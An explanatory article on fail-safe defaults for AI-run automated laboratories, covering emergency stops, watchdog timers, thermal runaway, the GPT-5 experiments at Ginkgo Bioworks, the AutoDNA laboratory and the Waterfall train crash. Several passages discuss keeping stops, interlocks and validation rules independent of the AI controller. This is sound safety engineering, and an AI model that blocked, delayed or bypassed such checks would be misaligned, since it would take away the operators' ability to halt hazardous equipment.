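# Fail-safe defaults for AI systems running automated laboratories

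## Automated laboratories and what a fail-safe default is

An automated laboratory uses robots and instruments to carry out experiments that people would otherwise do by hand. Drug companies and clinical testing services have long used such equipment to repeat a few operations many thousands of times. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the experiments, using the results of earlier ones. A cloud laboratory sells automated work to customers who send instructions over the internet, while the laboratory's own staff run the site. In all of these laboratories, software called the controller, which may be AI or conventional, decides what the machines do next.

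AI systems that run laboratory equipment predate language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control such equipment directly, in 1990. King's group later built Adam, a robot that selected and ran experiments on yeast genes, and Eve, which screened candidate drugs.

Most laboratory safety practice relies on a person at the bench who can smell solvent, hear a pump straining and switch off the equipment. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, based on the premise that they lose that person's presence and judgment. With nobody there, the equipment needs a fail-safe default, which is something it does without a new decision when a fault occurs or supervision stops.

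### Five layers and who can stop them

King compares a well-built automated laboratory to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. The laboratory turns a scientific aim into an experimental design, then a formal protocol, a schedule, commands for particular devices, and finally motion and heat. Grouping the early steps and adding the building, which supplies power and air, gives five layers.

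| Layer | What it does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Chooses experiments and interprets results | The researcher in charge, through software |
| Scheduler | Assigns steps to instruments and samples | The laboratory's operators, who can pause or cancel a run |
| Instrument drivers | Turn each step into commands that one device accepts | Operators or engineers, by blocking commands to the device |
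| Hardware | Moves, heats, pumps, spins and measures | Anyone in the room, with an emergency stop; interlocks, with nobody in the room |
| Building systems | Supply power, cooling water, gas and ventilation | Facilities staff or firefighters, at the breaker or valve |

An emergency stop is a control that halts hazardous machinery at once and must be deliberately reset before the machinery can restart. An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless a safety condition is met, such as a door being closed.

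A stop at one layer does not reliably reach the others. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent runs a chemical analysis instrument. A researcher above the agent can stop it, and a validation service below it checks every request before the instrument acts. Stopping an agent like this prevents new requests, but it does not stop a centrifuge that is already spinning.

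*LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, has 28 devices of 16 types, each with a hand-written driver. A stop order from higher-level software has to pass through these drivers and works only as well as the worst of them. Common standards do not yet solve this. According to the same paper, SiLA 2, the most mature open standard for connecting laboratory instruments, has no way to mark a command as hazardous or to declare a physical limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an architecture with a safety loop at the device itself, coordination on site and long-range reasoning in the cloud. That order seems right, since a stop at the device leaves the fewest things to go wrong between the decision and the motor.

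### Overnight and remote running in 2026

The A-Lab mixes, bakes and measures powders overnight with nobody present. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, when a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots halt and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can then log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company whose equipment OpenAI's GPT-5 has used to run experiments, now sells remote work through a cloud laboratory. The drug company Recursion has a robotic system in Salt Lake City that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week.

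*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, places most self-driving laboratories now in use at the lower levels of autonomy. But even a simple machine can run all night, and safety officers agree that this raises the risk. The University of Minnesota's *Unattended Operations* explains that a reaction is no more hazardous at night than by day, but it carries a higher risk because nobody is there to adjust it.

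The A-Lab's default is to halt and alert someone. This works if the laboratory actually halts, if the alert arrives, and if the halted laboratory stays harmless until morning. Three kinds of event break these conditions, and they are the triggers for a fail-safe default.

**Loss of human oversight.** The supervisors can no longer see what the laboratory is doing or get instructions to it, for example because the student sleeps through the alert or the network goes down. This can happen even when nothing inside the laboratory is wrong.

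**Failed containment.** Containment means the barriers, airflow and waste treatment that keep a hazardous material inside a laboratory. It fails when a sealed cabinet leaks, an exhaust fan stops or untreated waste reaches a drain. Halting the robots may achieve little because the material is already escaping. If the halt also shuts off the ventilation, it could make things worse.

A stop is **disabled or sabotaged** when it no longer works because, for example, a wire has come loose behind the button, a technician has bridged a door switch, or an intruder has altered the shutdown program. The laboratory may look normal, but it has lost its protection against the next fault, and people may not discover this until that fault occurs.

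### Safe states, and stops that need no power

A safe state is a condition of the equipment and materials in which harm is unlikely even if nobody intervenes. For a robot arm, that usually means standing still with the motors off and the brakes on. For other equipment, the safe state is less obvious, and someone has to work it out in advance. The survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that designers first identify the hazardous states, then define the safe stop and who has authority to restart.

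A fail-safe design moves to a safe state when something breaks. A fail-operational design keeps an essential function running through the fault because no state is safe without it, as with the exhaust fan on a cabinet full of toxic vapour. Universities mostly ask for fail-safe designs. The University of Bath's rules for unattended experiments, by Robarts (2024), require equipment to fail to a safe condition if water, gas or electricity gives out, and call for a shutdown procedure of three clear steps that anyone, including security staff, could follow. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* lists typical devices, such as a cut-off that trips when a heater overshoots, a valve that shuts when a flow goes wrong, and a pressure relief device.

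The most dependable fail-safe designs need no power to stop. Hazardous equipment runs only while it receives energy, so losing that energy for any reason turns it off. For instance, an electric current can hold a brake open against a spring, which closes the brake if the current fails. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a manual page for a robot that stacks and moves trays of samples, describes a safety circuit that works this way. Pressing the red button interrupts the circuit, which disables the motors. In such a circuit, a cut cable has the same effect as the button. If a stop instead depends on sending a message, the machine keeps running when the message fails to arrive.

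Software can use the same logic as the safety circuit. A heartbeat is a regular signal showing that a person, program or connection is still working. A watchdog timer at the receiving end counts down and restarts with each heartbeat. If it reaches zero, the watchdog stops the machine. The watchdog belongs on the machine's side of the connection because a stop order can't cross a broken link. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a system that has its heartbeats in a small service beside the instrument's own computer.

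A longer timer causes fewer false trips but delays the response to a real loss of signal. Suppose heartbeats come every ten seconds and the network loses one in a hundred at random. A watchdog that trips after two missed beats in a row will trip falsely nearly once a day. Waiting for three reduces that to about once in four months, but the machine takes ten seconds longer to react to a real loss. Actual networks lose signals in bursts, so the real rate of false trips would probably be higher.

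A heartbeat is also limited because it shows only that the sender is running. A program can keep sending one while its human supervisor is asleep. Railways addressed this problem long ago with dead-man controls, which tie the signal to the driver's body and stop the train when the driver lets go.

### Three ways to stop, and why a reset must not restart

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard for the electrical equipment of machines that engineers know as IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a robot maker's summary, gives them as follows:

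- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a halt under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings it to a halt under control and leaves the power on.

Category 2 is suitable for pausing a machine. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out where there is danger, which leaves categories 0 and 1 for emergencies. Designers choose between those two by risk assessment. Category 0 depends least on the equipment, since nothing has to work for the power to go off, but the machine then coasts. Agilent warns that its robot arm may keep moving after someone presses the button until it reaches the end of its travel or hits something. Category 1 can brake with the motors, but it relies on the drive electronics for a moment longer. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* recommends braking systems that keep an arm from dropping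 when the power goes off.

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the rules for the emergency stop. A single human action triggers the stop, which overrides every other function of the machine but must not impair other protection such as fire suppression. The stop stays in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine, which needs a separate command to restart.

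That last rule exists because the person at the button may not know whether it is safe to start the machine. A colleague may be reaching into the far side, or the jam that prompted the stop may still be there. If releasing the button also started the motors, the machine could move before anyone had checked. Making release and restart separate acts leaves room for an inspection, which ISO 13850 requires. IDEC's *Intended resetting* quotes a clause under which the machine's instructions must tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, adds that the standard allows a person to reset the stop only at the device somebody pressed, not from a higher-level control centre.

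If an emergency stop is triggered in an unattended laboratory, someone has to go there to clear it, because neither the AI controller nor a student at home can do so remotely.

### When cutting all power is dangerous

Under ISO 13850, whoever presses the emergency stop button should also not have to consider what will happen as a result. This is sensible because people in an emergency have no time to do so, but it means the designer must work out all the consequences in advance. In a chemistry laboratory, the button cannot simply switch everything off.

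JRC's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a bulletin on chemical accidents from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains thermal runaway using a vessel of reactants that give off heat as they combine. The controller warms the mixture to its working temperature and holds it there while a stirrer spreads the heat and a cooling jacket removes the excess. The rate of heat production rises exponentially with temperature, while the rate of heat loss rises only linearly, roughly as UA(T − T꜀), where T is the temperature of the mixture, T꜀ is that of the coolant, A is the area of the wall between them and U measures how easily heat crosses it. The temperature holds as long as heat loss can match heat production. Once it can't, the mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat.

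Cutting all the power turns off the heater, which helps. But it also stops the coolant flow, so the coolant temperature T꜀ rises, and the stirrer, so the heat-transfer coefficient U falls and hot spots form. The temperature rise that follows depends on how much material has yet to react. If the full reaction would warm the mixture by 100 °C with no heat escaping, and 40% of the material remains, the rise is about 40 °C, which may be enough to set off a second reaction that decomposes the mixture.

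This has happened in factories. ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, records a transformer fire that cut the power to a building at a pharmaceutical plant. The stirrers and cooling stopped, the reaction in one reactor ran out of control, its safety vent opened, and the hot mixture sprayed an employee and six firefighters. The site's hazard study had not covered any comparable case. ARIA also records an electrical fire at another French plant, where the equipment switched to its safety mode as designed. But without cooling or stirring, the reactor reached 100 °C instead of 50 °C, and a safety valve released about 280 kg of ammonia.

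JRC's *Learning from incidents involving power supply failures* (2021) covers 90 chemical incidents that involved a power failure. Reactors lost cooling or stirring in 16 of them. The set contains only cases that went wrong, so we cannot use it to estimate how often power cuts cause harm. Factory reactors also hold tonnes, while a small laboratory flask has far more surface for its volume and sheds heat more easily. The risk in a laboratory is therefore smaller, but a controller cannot treat it as zero for every reaction it might choose.

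A better default for the heated vessel is to turn off the heater and close the feed of fresh reactant while the stirrer, coolant and fume extraction keep running on backup power. ISO 13850 allows this. It requires that the stop create no additional hazards, and it permits a set shutdown sequence and auxiliary equipment that keeps running. The remedies at the two French plants were similar, with backup power in one case and an emergency cooling circuit in the other. But backup supplies can also fail, as they did in 33 of JRC's 90 incidents. Where the chemistry permits, a more robust approach is to keep so little unreacted material in the vessel at any time that losing every system at once is tolerable.

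### What a stop costs

A controller should not stop at every doubt, because restarting takes work and may not be possible. Agilent's manual warns, "You might not be able to resume a protocol after an emergency stop," and tells operators never to use the emergency stop as a pause button. To recover, a person has to clear away any dropped trays, check that the gripper is still straight, twist the button to release it, and decide whether the software should retry the interrupted step, skip it or abandon it. After a collision, the robot also has to find its reference position again, and the operator has to verify the points where it picks up and sets down trays.

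Zhu and colleagues point out that laboratory operations take minutes to hours and consume reagents and sometimes irreplaceable samples. If the system stops at 2 a.m. and nobody can reset it until 8 a.m., the samples wait for six hours, which may ruin the whole run even if every machine is intact.

A spurious trip is an automatic shutdown when there was no danger, so it causes all of these losses without any benefit. It may also do harm more slowly, as people learn to work around the protection. JRC describes a plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, where staff routinely shut off pressure-relief valves to keep them from leaking. In 1999 a power failure stopped the plant's pumps while its gas-fired boilers went on making steam. With the relief systems impaired, several vessels exploded and injured 29 employees. Those valves were leaking rather than tripping, but spurious trips create the same temptation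 to disable a safety device that interferes with production.

Laboratories therefore have good reason to include intermediate states between running and an emergency stop. Agilent's software has an ordinary pause. The protocol that Zhu and colleagues propose, which existed only on paper as of June 2026, gives every task distinct states for a safety hold, a pause on a fault and a wait for a sample. When a controller loses contact with its supervisors and nothing else is wrong, it will often be enough for it to finish the current movement, put the samples somewhere stable and start nothing new. A person in the path of a robot arm warrants an emergency stop, whatever happens to the samples.

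### Why the stop must not depend on the AI

King says emergency stops "must remain independent of the AI system" and that even the most capable planner should be physically unable to override an interlock. European machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but the argument for keeping it independent is an engineering one.

A stop may be needed because the controller has gone wrong. It may have crashed, misread a sensor or, as King notes, combined individually permitted steps into a dangerous sequence. If the stop runs through the same software, the fault that creates the danger can also disable the stop. Suppose the controller does something dangerous once in 100 runs and a separate stop fails once in 1,000 uses. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in 100,000 runs. If the stop is inside the controller, the two rates can no longer be multiplied,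 and in the worst case both fail together once in 100 runs.

Engineers call this a common mode failure. A shared power supply or cable duct can cause one as easily as shared code can. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends different technologies, independent utilities and physical separation. A stop button on its own wire would not meet this recommendation if it sent its signal to the same computer as everything else.

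The controller can safely be allowed to trigger a stop, and it may detect trouble before any simple sensor does. But it should have no way to block, delay or reset a stop. The same applies to the watchdogs and interlocks. These matter more at night than the emergency stop button, because ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop as one started by a human action, and nobody is in an empty laboratory to press the button.

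## AI-run biology: GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks and the AutoDNA laboratory

Two projects published in 2026 show how laboratories check an AI system's work before their equipment carries it out. In February, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of biochemical experiments, which Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston carried out. In November, *Nature* published a paper on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments and write the code that drives the instruments. Both teams describe their checks before a run in some detail, but much less is public about what the machines do if somebody loses contact with a run in progress.

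### How a cloud laboratory fills an order

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical paper on the GPT-5 project by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the route an order took in Boston.

The order arrives as a structured file that lists what goes into each of the 384 wells of a plastic plate. Validation software checks the file against rules, such as which reagents the laboratory stocks and how much liquid a well may receive. If the file passes, other software converts it into a run on Catalyst, Ginkgo's control program. Catalyst follows a protocol, which is a set sequence of instrument operations, and schedules the run around other jobs on the same equipment. The equipment stands on carts, each with one type of instrument, such as a centrifuge or an incubator, and a robotic arm that moves plates in and out of it. A track carries plates between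 carts. After the last measurement, the software sends the data back.

Sharing equipment makes the timing uncertain. Smith and colleagues planned for most plates to incubate for 20 hours, but when the laboratory was busy some stayed in for up to 30. Such delays are normal there and make the measurements less comparable, but they aren't dangerous, so if the laboratory loses contact with a customer, it can safely leave a plate where it is for several hours.

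According to the paper's list of contributions, eight people prepared reagents, loaded and unloaded the carts, and did the experiments that still had to be done by hand. Five helped with software. Six monitored the laboratory remotely, so at least some of the people watching for trouble were not on site. A 20-hour incubation always runs past the end of the working day, but Smith and colleagues do not say who was in the building at night.

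### Whose orders to accept

A cloud laboratory also has to decide which customers to serve. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends safeguards like those for companies that make DNA to order. The laboratory would screen each request for hazardous features and check that the customer is legitimate, as banks do in "know your customer" screening. It also recommends standards, legislation and industry groups to support these checks. Without them, a customer turned away by one laboratory could try another.

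The post disputes the claim that biology already has hundreds of cloud laboratories. Its author sees real risks in the technology but does not rank them among the most urgent biological risks, and still thinks it reasonable to build safeguards now because automation will improve. The number of laboratories matters for policy because a handful of companies could agree among themselves on screening rules and on what their machines should do when contact is lost, while hundreds would probably need a regulator. Any count also depends on how "cloud laboratory" is defined. AutoDNA takes plain-language requests from several users at once, but it is a university research platform, so people might disagree about whether to include it.

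AI customers make it more important to screen individual requests. In Boston, the customer was a company that Ginkgo knew well, and Ginkgo would have needed to check its identity only once. GPT-5 then supplied designs for an average of more than three plates a day for six months. Knowing the customer would not have revealed whether any of those designs was hazardous.

### What GPT-5 decided, and what people decided

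Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A technician breaks cells open and mixes their contents (the lysate) with salts, sugars, other chemicals, and DNA that encodes the desired protein. The ingredients interact, so finding a cheap recipe takes many trials. OpenAI and Ginkgo asked GPT-5 to lower the cost per gram of one test protein, which is easy to measure because it glows green.

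GPT-5 chose the recipes. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls. The model designed the first round without any experimental data, then analysed the results of each round and proposed new recipes. It also kept a laboratory notebook. In Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty called her first sight of an entry "the really wild moment". The notebook gave staff a way to supervise the model. Early entries identified the large differences between copies of the same recipe as a problem, and staff changed several stock solutions so that the dispensers could measure them more accurately.

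The project tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates in six months. The six main rounds account for 29,527 of the recipes and 480 of the plates. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford set the earlier benchmark, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

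Some of the credit belongs to the staff, who improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design before the fourth round. In that round GPT-5 gained a computer, internet access and a preprint describing the previous best recipe. Performance jumped, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. People also ran the follow-up tests behind the 40% figure by hand, in small tubes. OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has shown the result for only one protein and one cell-free system, and that people had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling.

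Ginkgo employees controlled the protocols and the stock of reagents, the two most important decisions for safety. They wrote every protocol, so GPT-5 could choose what went into a well but not what the robots did with the plate. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional reagents, and staff bought those that were commercially available and added them to the permitted list. The model could use a reagent only after a person had ordered it and put it on a cart.

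### The check between the model and the robots

Smith and colleagues wrote their validation rules with Pydantic, a software library that checks whether data has the required form. The rules applied at three levels:

- For the whole plate, they covered its layout and the number and position of the controls.
- For each recipe, they required the right number of copies.
- For each list of ingredients, they allowed only reagents in the inventory, in permitted volumes.

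Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. For the first three rounds, a second language model acting as a principal investigator also graded the designs that passed. The team dropped the grading for the next two rounds and costs still fell, so the grades may have added little.

OpenAI says the validation was meant to ensure that the platform could physically carry out each design. A hazardous mixture would pass this kind of feasibility check as long as every ingredient was in stock and every volume was within range.

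Two of the 480 plates (about 0.4%) had basic design flaws that the team discovered only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the amount of a required ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The team then tightened the rule. In the other, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error that reduced its part of the recipe to glucose and ribose in every well, and the plate produced no protein. Smith and colleagues take the low number as evidence that the system worked remarkably well, and it is a good record for a research tool.

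It is weaker as evidence about safety. Neither the validation nor anything during the run stopped the two plates. They were harmless because a full plate held less than 8 ml of liquid and no living cells, and no recipe that GPT-5 could write from the available ingredients was likely to hurt anyone. A laboratory with the same validation but more dangerous stock could not count on its plates being harmless.

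From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had access to the validation rules. This is harmless if the model cannot access the copy that protects the robots. King requires the same kind of independence for emergency stops. Smith and colleagues do not say where that copy of the rules ran.

### How AutoDNA plans and checks its work

AutoDNA leaves more to the AI. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, describes its six language-model agents, which communicate in ordinary language. A user types a request, such as a test for a particular genetic sequence. A planning agent drafts a procedure with help from one agent that searches scientific literature and another that tracks the reagents in stock. A programming agent turns the procedure into code, and an execution agent schedules the code, runs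 it and reports the results. If the results are poor, a sixth agent suggests a reason and the planner tries again.

The programming agent uses the instruments' technical documents to reduce each instrument to a few basic services, described in plain language. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, one service sets a temperature and another starts the reaction. When Wu and colleagues removed the plain-language descriptions, the agent wrote only abstract pseudocode without commands for any particular instrument.

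The instrument descriptions also help the agent find mistakes. In one test, its code left out a reagent transfer, so the thermal cycler and the fluorescence reader would have run on empty wells. The agent noticed the omission by comparing the code with the descriptions, and inserted the missing step. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that in the version *Nature* published, AutoDNA also runs the generated code in a simulation before the instruments receive it. Such a simulation can follow each sample from step to step and reject, for example, a measurement on an instrument that does not yet hold the sample.

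A simulation can only test code against a description of the laboratory, so it won't reveal a dropped tube or a worn, loose gripper. Ginkgo's validation has the same limit, but its employees wrote a small number of protocols and could work out in advance where each one can safely pause. AutoDNA's agents may write a sequence that nobody has seen before, so its safe states would have to come from rules about individual instruments and materials that apply to any sequence.

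### When something went wrong in Shanghai

Wu and colleagues document one automatic pause in detail. Three users had submitted requests at the same time, and the code for one request needed a heater that another experiment was using. The attempt to move the tubes failed, and the execution agent paused the run. The programming agent then rewrote the code to use a free thermal cycler that could hold the same temperature, and the run continued. The three experiments took 304 minutes in total, compared with 473 minutes one after another.

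Here the pause led to a sensible recovery, but the fault was easy to handle because every instrument was working and the system could identify which one was busy. A broken instrument is harder to handle, because the software may be unable to determine what state the samples are in or whether it is safe to move them.

The longest demonstration stored a short quotation in DNA and read it back. According to the preprint, this took 25 instruments, 9,365 hardware steps and 163 hours, and people intervened only to replenish reagents. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a Chinese news report on the published paper, gives 11,382 hardware operations. Turner reports that in the published work people also helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026) lists the remaining human work as restocking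 reagents, replacing consumables and servicing the equipment.

Some failures are likely in runs this long. If faults are independent, a system has at least an even chance of completing 11,382 operations without one only if each operation fails no more than about once in 16,000 attempts. Few laboratory robots are likely to be that reliable, so a system like AutoDNA will sometimes stop at night with samples in its instruments. Neither Turner nor 江 describes how AutoDNA detected its equipment failures, or whether the other instruments kept working until somebody came. Both details would be especially useful for designing fail-safe defaults.

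### The dispute over oversight

In *Nature*'s news story on AutoDNA, which Turner quotes, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objects that once users have set up an experiment, they are no longer in the loop and "can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress.

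Lucks is right that somebody should be able to follow the run, but the user may be the wrong person. Wu and colleagues built AutoDNA partly for non-experts, who might not recognise a dangerous fault as it develops. A supervisor who knows the equipment would be more useful. But even an expert could not approve every action. The week-long run in the preprint averaged about one hardware step a minute, so a supervisor who slept for eight hours would miss around 460 steps. The supervisor therefore has to authorise a whole plan, or just the few steps that matter most.

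Chen's two measures also behave differently when contact with the supervisor is lost. If a step needs authorisation, it does not run, so the laboratory waits by default. If the supervisor only has the power to pause, the experiment continues. A watchdog in the laboratory would prevent this by pausing the experiment when it stopped receiving a heartbeat signal from the supervisor.

In a commentary that accompanied the paper, James Zou wrote, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" (quoted by Turner). Operational safety means that the laboratory carries out its instructions without accidents, while biosecurity means keeping dangerous biological materials and abilities away from people who would misuse them. A harmful experiment that runs without errors would pass both AutoDNA's simulation and Ginkgo's validation. Zou therefore wants laboratories to screen experiments before running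 them.

Turner agrees, and also recommends access controls and records of who authorised the work. He wants evaluations to test what users can do with the complete system, including whether the screening catches prohibited experiments. Such evaluations require AI agents that can take actions as well as write text. Turner points to research at RAND, an American policy institute, on whether software barriers can restrict AI agents' use of biological tools. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and in Turner's view the paper does not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous biology. OpenAI accepts that the GPT-5 results may have implications for biosecurity, and says it assesses them under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

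When a laboratory loses its supervisors, finishing the current plate is often best for operational safety, because it leaves the equipment empty and the samples in a known place. But if there is any doubt about who ordered the work or why, finishing may be the worst choice, because it completes the product. A controller can't always determine which case applies. Stabilising the samples and starting nothing new is a reasonable default in both cases, as long as nothing leaves the laboratory without a person's approval.

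### If the connection drops

Neither the main text of Smith and colleagues' paper nor OpenAI's account describes what Ginkgo's laboratory does when it loses contact with GPT-5. The loss would probably do little harm, because each plate's recipe is complete before the run begins and the protocols belong to Ginkgo. The robots could finish the plates in progress and would then have no new designs to start. Losing contact with the customer should have much the same effect, and the results would wait until somebody collected them.

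Losing the people who monitor the laboratory remotely is more serious, and the public accounts do not cover this either. Smith and colleagues credit six people with monitoring it but do not say whether the carts would pause without them, how long that would take, or who would go to the site.

AutoDNA's preprint likewise describes no emergency stop and no response to a lost connection. While the experiment runs, its agents adjust the schedule to the instruments' current state and rewrite code when there is a conflict. Wu and colleagues do not say where the agents' language models run, but if they run on a distant server, a network failure during this work could leave the experiment stuck with tubes still in a heater. Losing the user would probably change nothing, because the system needs nothing more from the user after the request, which is what worries Lucks. Chen speaks of monitoring and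 pausing as things the laboratory would need, which suggests that AutoDNA had no formal arrangement for them. If so, it probably had no default for a supervisor's absence either.

Both laboratories can tolerate these gaps for now because their experiments pose little risk if left unattended. A forgotten plate of cell-free mixture or tube of DNA may spoil, but it won't grow or spread. Living cultures, however, can keep growing in an incubator after the robots have stopped.

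## Loss of the human operator: the dead-man pedal in the Waterfall train crash

A laboratory must be able to detect the loss of its supervisor before it can respond, because a supervisor who has collapsed or fallen asleep cannot report it. Railways have dealt with this problem for about a century, mainly with dead-man controls, which stop the train when the driver lets go. On 31 January 2003, near Waterfall in New South Wales, Australia, a dead-man pedal failed to stop a train after its driver collapsed, and seven people died.

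### How a dead-man control works

A steam locomotive needed a driver and a fireman, so if one collapsed the other could stop the train. An electric train needs only one person in the cab, so designers added dead-man controls to stop the train if the driver collapsed.

ARTC's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), written for the Australian Rail Track Corporation's network in New South Wales, describes a spring-loaded handle or pedal that the driver holds in a set position. If the driver lets go, a valve opens and empties the brake pipe, an air line that runs along the train. The fall in pressure applies the brakes and cuts power to the motors. A burst pipe has the same effect, so the design is fail-safe. To reset the system, the driver has to apply the brake or turn off the power before taking hold of the control again.

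The train at Waterfall was a Tangara, a double-deck electric type. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, its driver could either twist and hold a handle on the power lever or keep a foot on a pedal. The driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, because pressing it too lightly or too hard would trigger the emergency brake. In principle, this would stop the train whether the driver slumped onto the pedal or took their foot off it.

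### The crash

The train left Waterfall at 7:12 a.m. with 47 passengers, a driver in the front cab and a guard in the rear one. Shortly after clearing the platform, the driver applied full power. About 70 seconds later the train entered a left-hand curve at roughly 117 km/h. The speed limit on the curve was 60 km/h, and the train could not stay upright there above about 110 km/h. All four carriages rolled over, and the first two hit a rock cutting. The crash killed the driver and six passengers and injured everyone else on board.

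The state government set up a Special Commission of Inquiry under Peter McInerney. Its interim report, which NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident* summarises, concluded that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs then held the pedal in position. The Ministry's investigation was slightly more cautious, calling incapacitation highly probable. It also noted that the driver may have been exhausted, because he had just returned to very early shifts after five weeks' leave.

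In either case, the power lever stayed where the driver had last set it, at full power, because nothing required him to renew the setting. A laboratory heater or pump behaves the same way if it keeps following its last instruction.

### Why the pedal stayed down

After the crash, investigators measured the pedals on this train and five other Tangaras. Setting a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but holding it there took only 39 to 54 newtons, about the weight of 4 to 5.5 kg. Resting legs can easily supply that much. The railway had specified a minimum force for setting the pedal but none for holding it.

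The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators asked three police officers of similar height and weight to pretend to be unconscious in a driving simulator, and then repeated some of the trials in the unused cab of a moving train. They found that a person over 110 kg with both feet well forward could hold the pedal in position without trying.

The pedal on the crashed train still worked as its designers intended. Drivers tested their pedals every day, and at the 90-day inspection an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until a light came on. These tests confirmed that the equipment responded to a foot, but nobody tested whether an unconscious driver would release the pedal. The railway had wrongly treated pressure on the pedal as proof that the driver was paying attention. A software heartbeat has the same weakness, because a program can keep sending the signal when it is no longer working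 properly.

### Fourteen years of warnings

In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, a driving instructor told the project's manager that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal in position. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, but accepted in 1991 that it was possible in theory for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters and risk assessments accumulated for another 12 years, but the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, did not make the pedal safer. Some drivers also deliberately bypassed the pedal.

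The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported testimony from a brake specialist who, in 1994 and again in 1999, had recommended adding a vigilance device. A railway committee rejected this, reasoning that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. Trials on a moving train after the crash showed that the motion would not reliably do so.

The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, warned in its report on another accident that the weight of a lower leg can be enough to hold a foot pedal. Railway Gazette reports that McInerney found the authority had ignored an incident in Victoria involving a very similar pedal. The standard response was that such an accident could not happen in New South Wales.

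Confidence in the pedal weakened other protections too. The authority set its medical rules on the assumption that the dead-man system would always stop the train if a driver collapsed. A doctor had passed this driver as fit in 2001, but the post-mortem found a blockage of up to 90% in one of his coronary arteries. Stricter medical checks and a better pedal would have been two separate defences, but the existing checks relied on the pedal.

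### Why the guard did not stop the train

The guard was the other planned defence. He had a working emergency brake valve in the rear cab, and his training workbook said that guards must be ready to stop the train immediately in an emergency, but he never touched the valve. He told the inquiry that he realised the train was out of control only when it did not brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

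To prevent the crash, the guard would have had to notice the speed, conclude that something was wrong with a driver he knew to be careful, and apply the brake, all in little over a minute. Drivers also expected guards to call them on the intercom or bell before using the brake, and waiting for a reply would have used some of that time.

In the week before the crash, 77 of 209 trains covered this stretch faster than the speed limits allowed, so high speed was a poor warning sign. The guard had no training in recognising a runaway train, and his shifts had probably left him very tired. Some junior guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers. *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident Final Report* (McInerney, 2005) includes poor teamwork between drivers and guards among the safety issues behind the crash.

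A second person is therefore a weak backup if that person has other duties, cannot see the operator and has to judge whether the operator has failed. The guard might have done better with an alarm for excessive speed and a rule to brake whenever it sounded. The Ministry's investigation lists such an alarm among the missing defences.

### The vigilance device

After the interim report, the state's premier announced that the Tangara fleet would get vigilance devices. A vigilance device is a timer that stops the train unless the driver responds at intervals. ARTC's standard sets out the cycle:

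1. The timer starts from the driver's last response. This can be a press of a button or an ordinary driving action, such as moving the power lever or sounding the horn.
2. If the driver does nothing for a set time, a light comes on in the cab.
3. If there is still no response, an alarm sounds.
4. If the driver does not respond to the alarm, the emergency brake comes on, and the driver cannot release it until a further period has passed.

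Holding the button down does not restart the timer, so the button does not have the weakness of the Waterfall pedal. On some systems a press counts only after the light has come on, so the driver has to notice the light.

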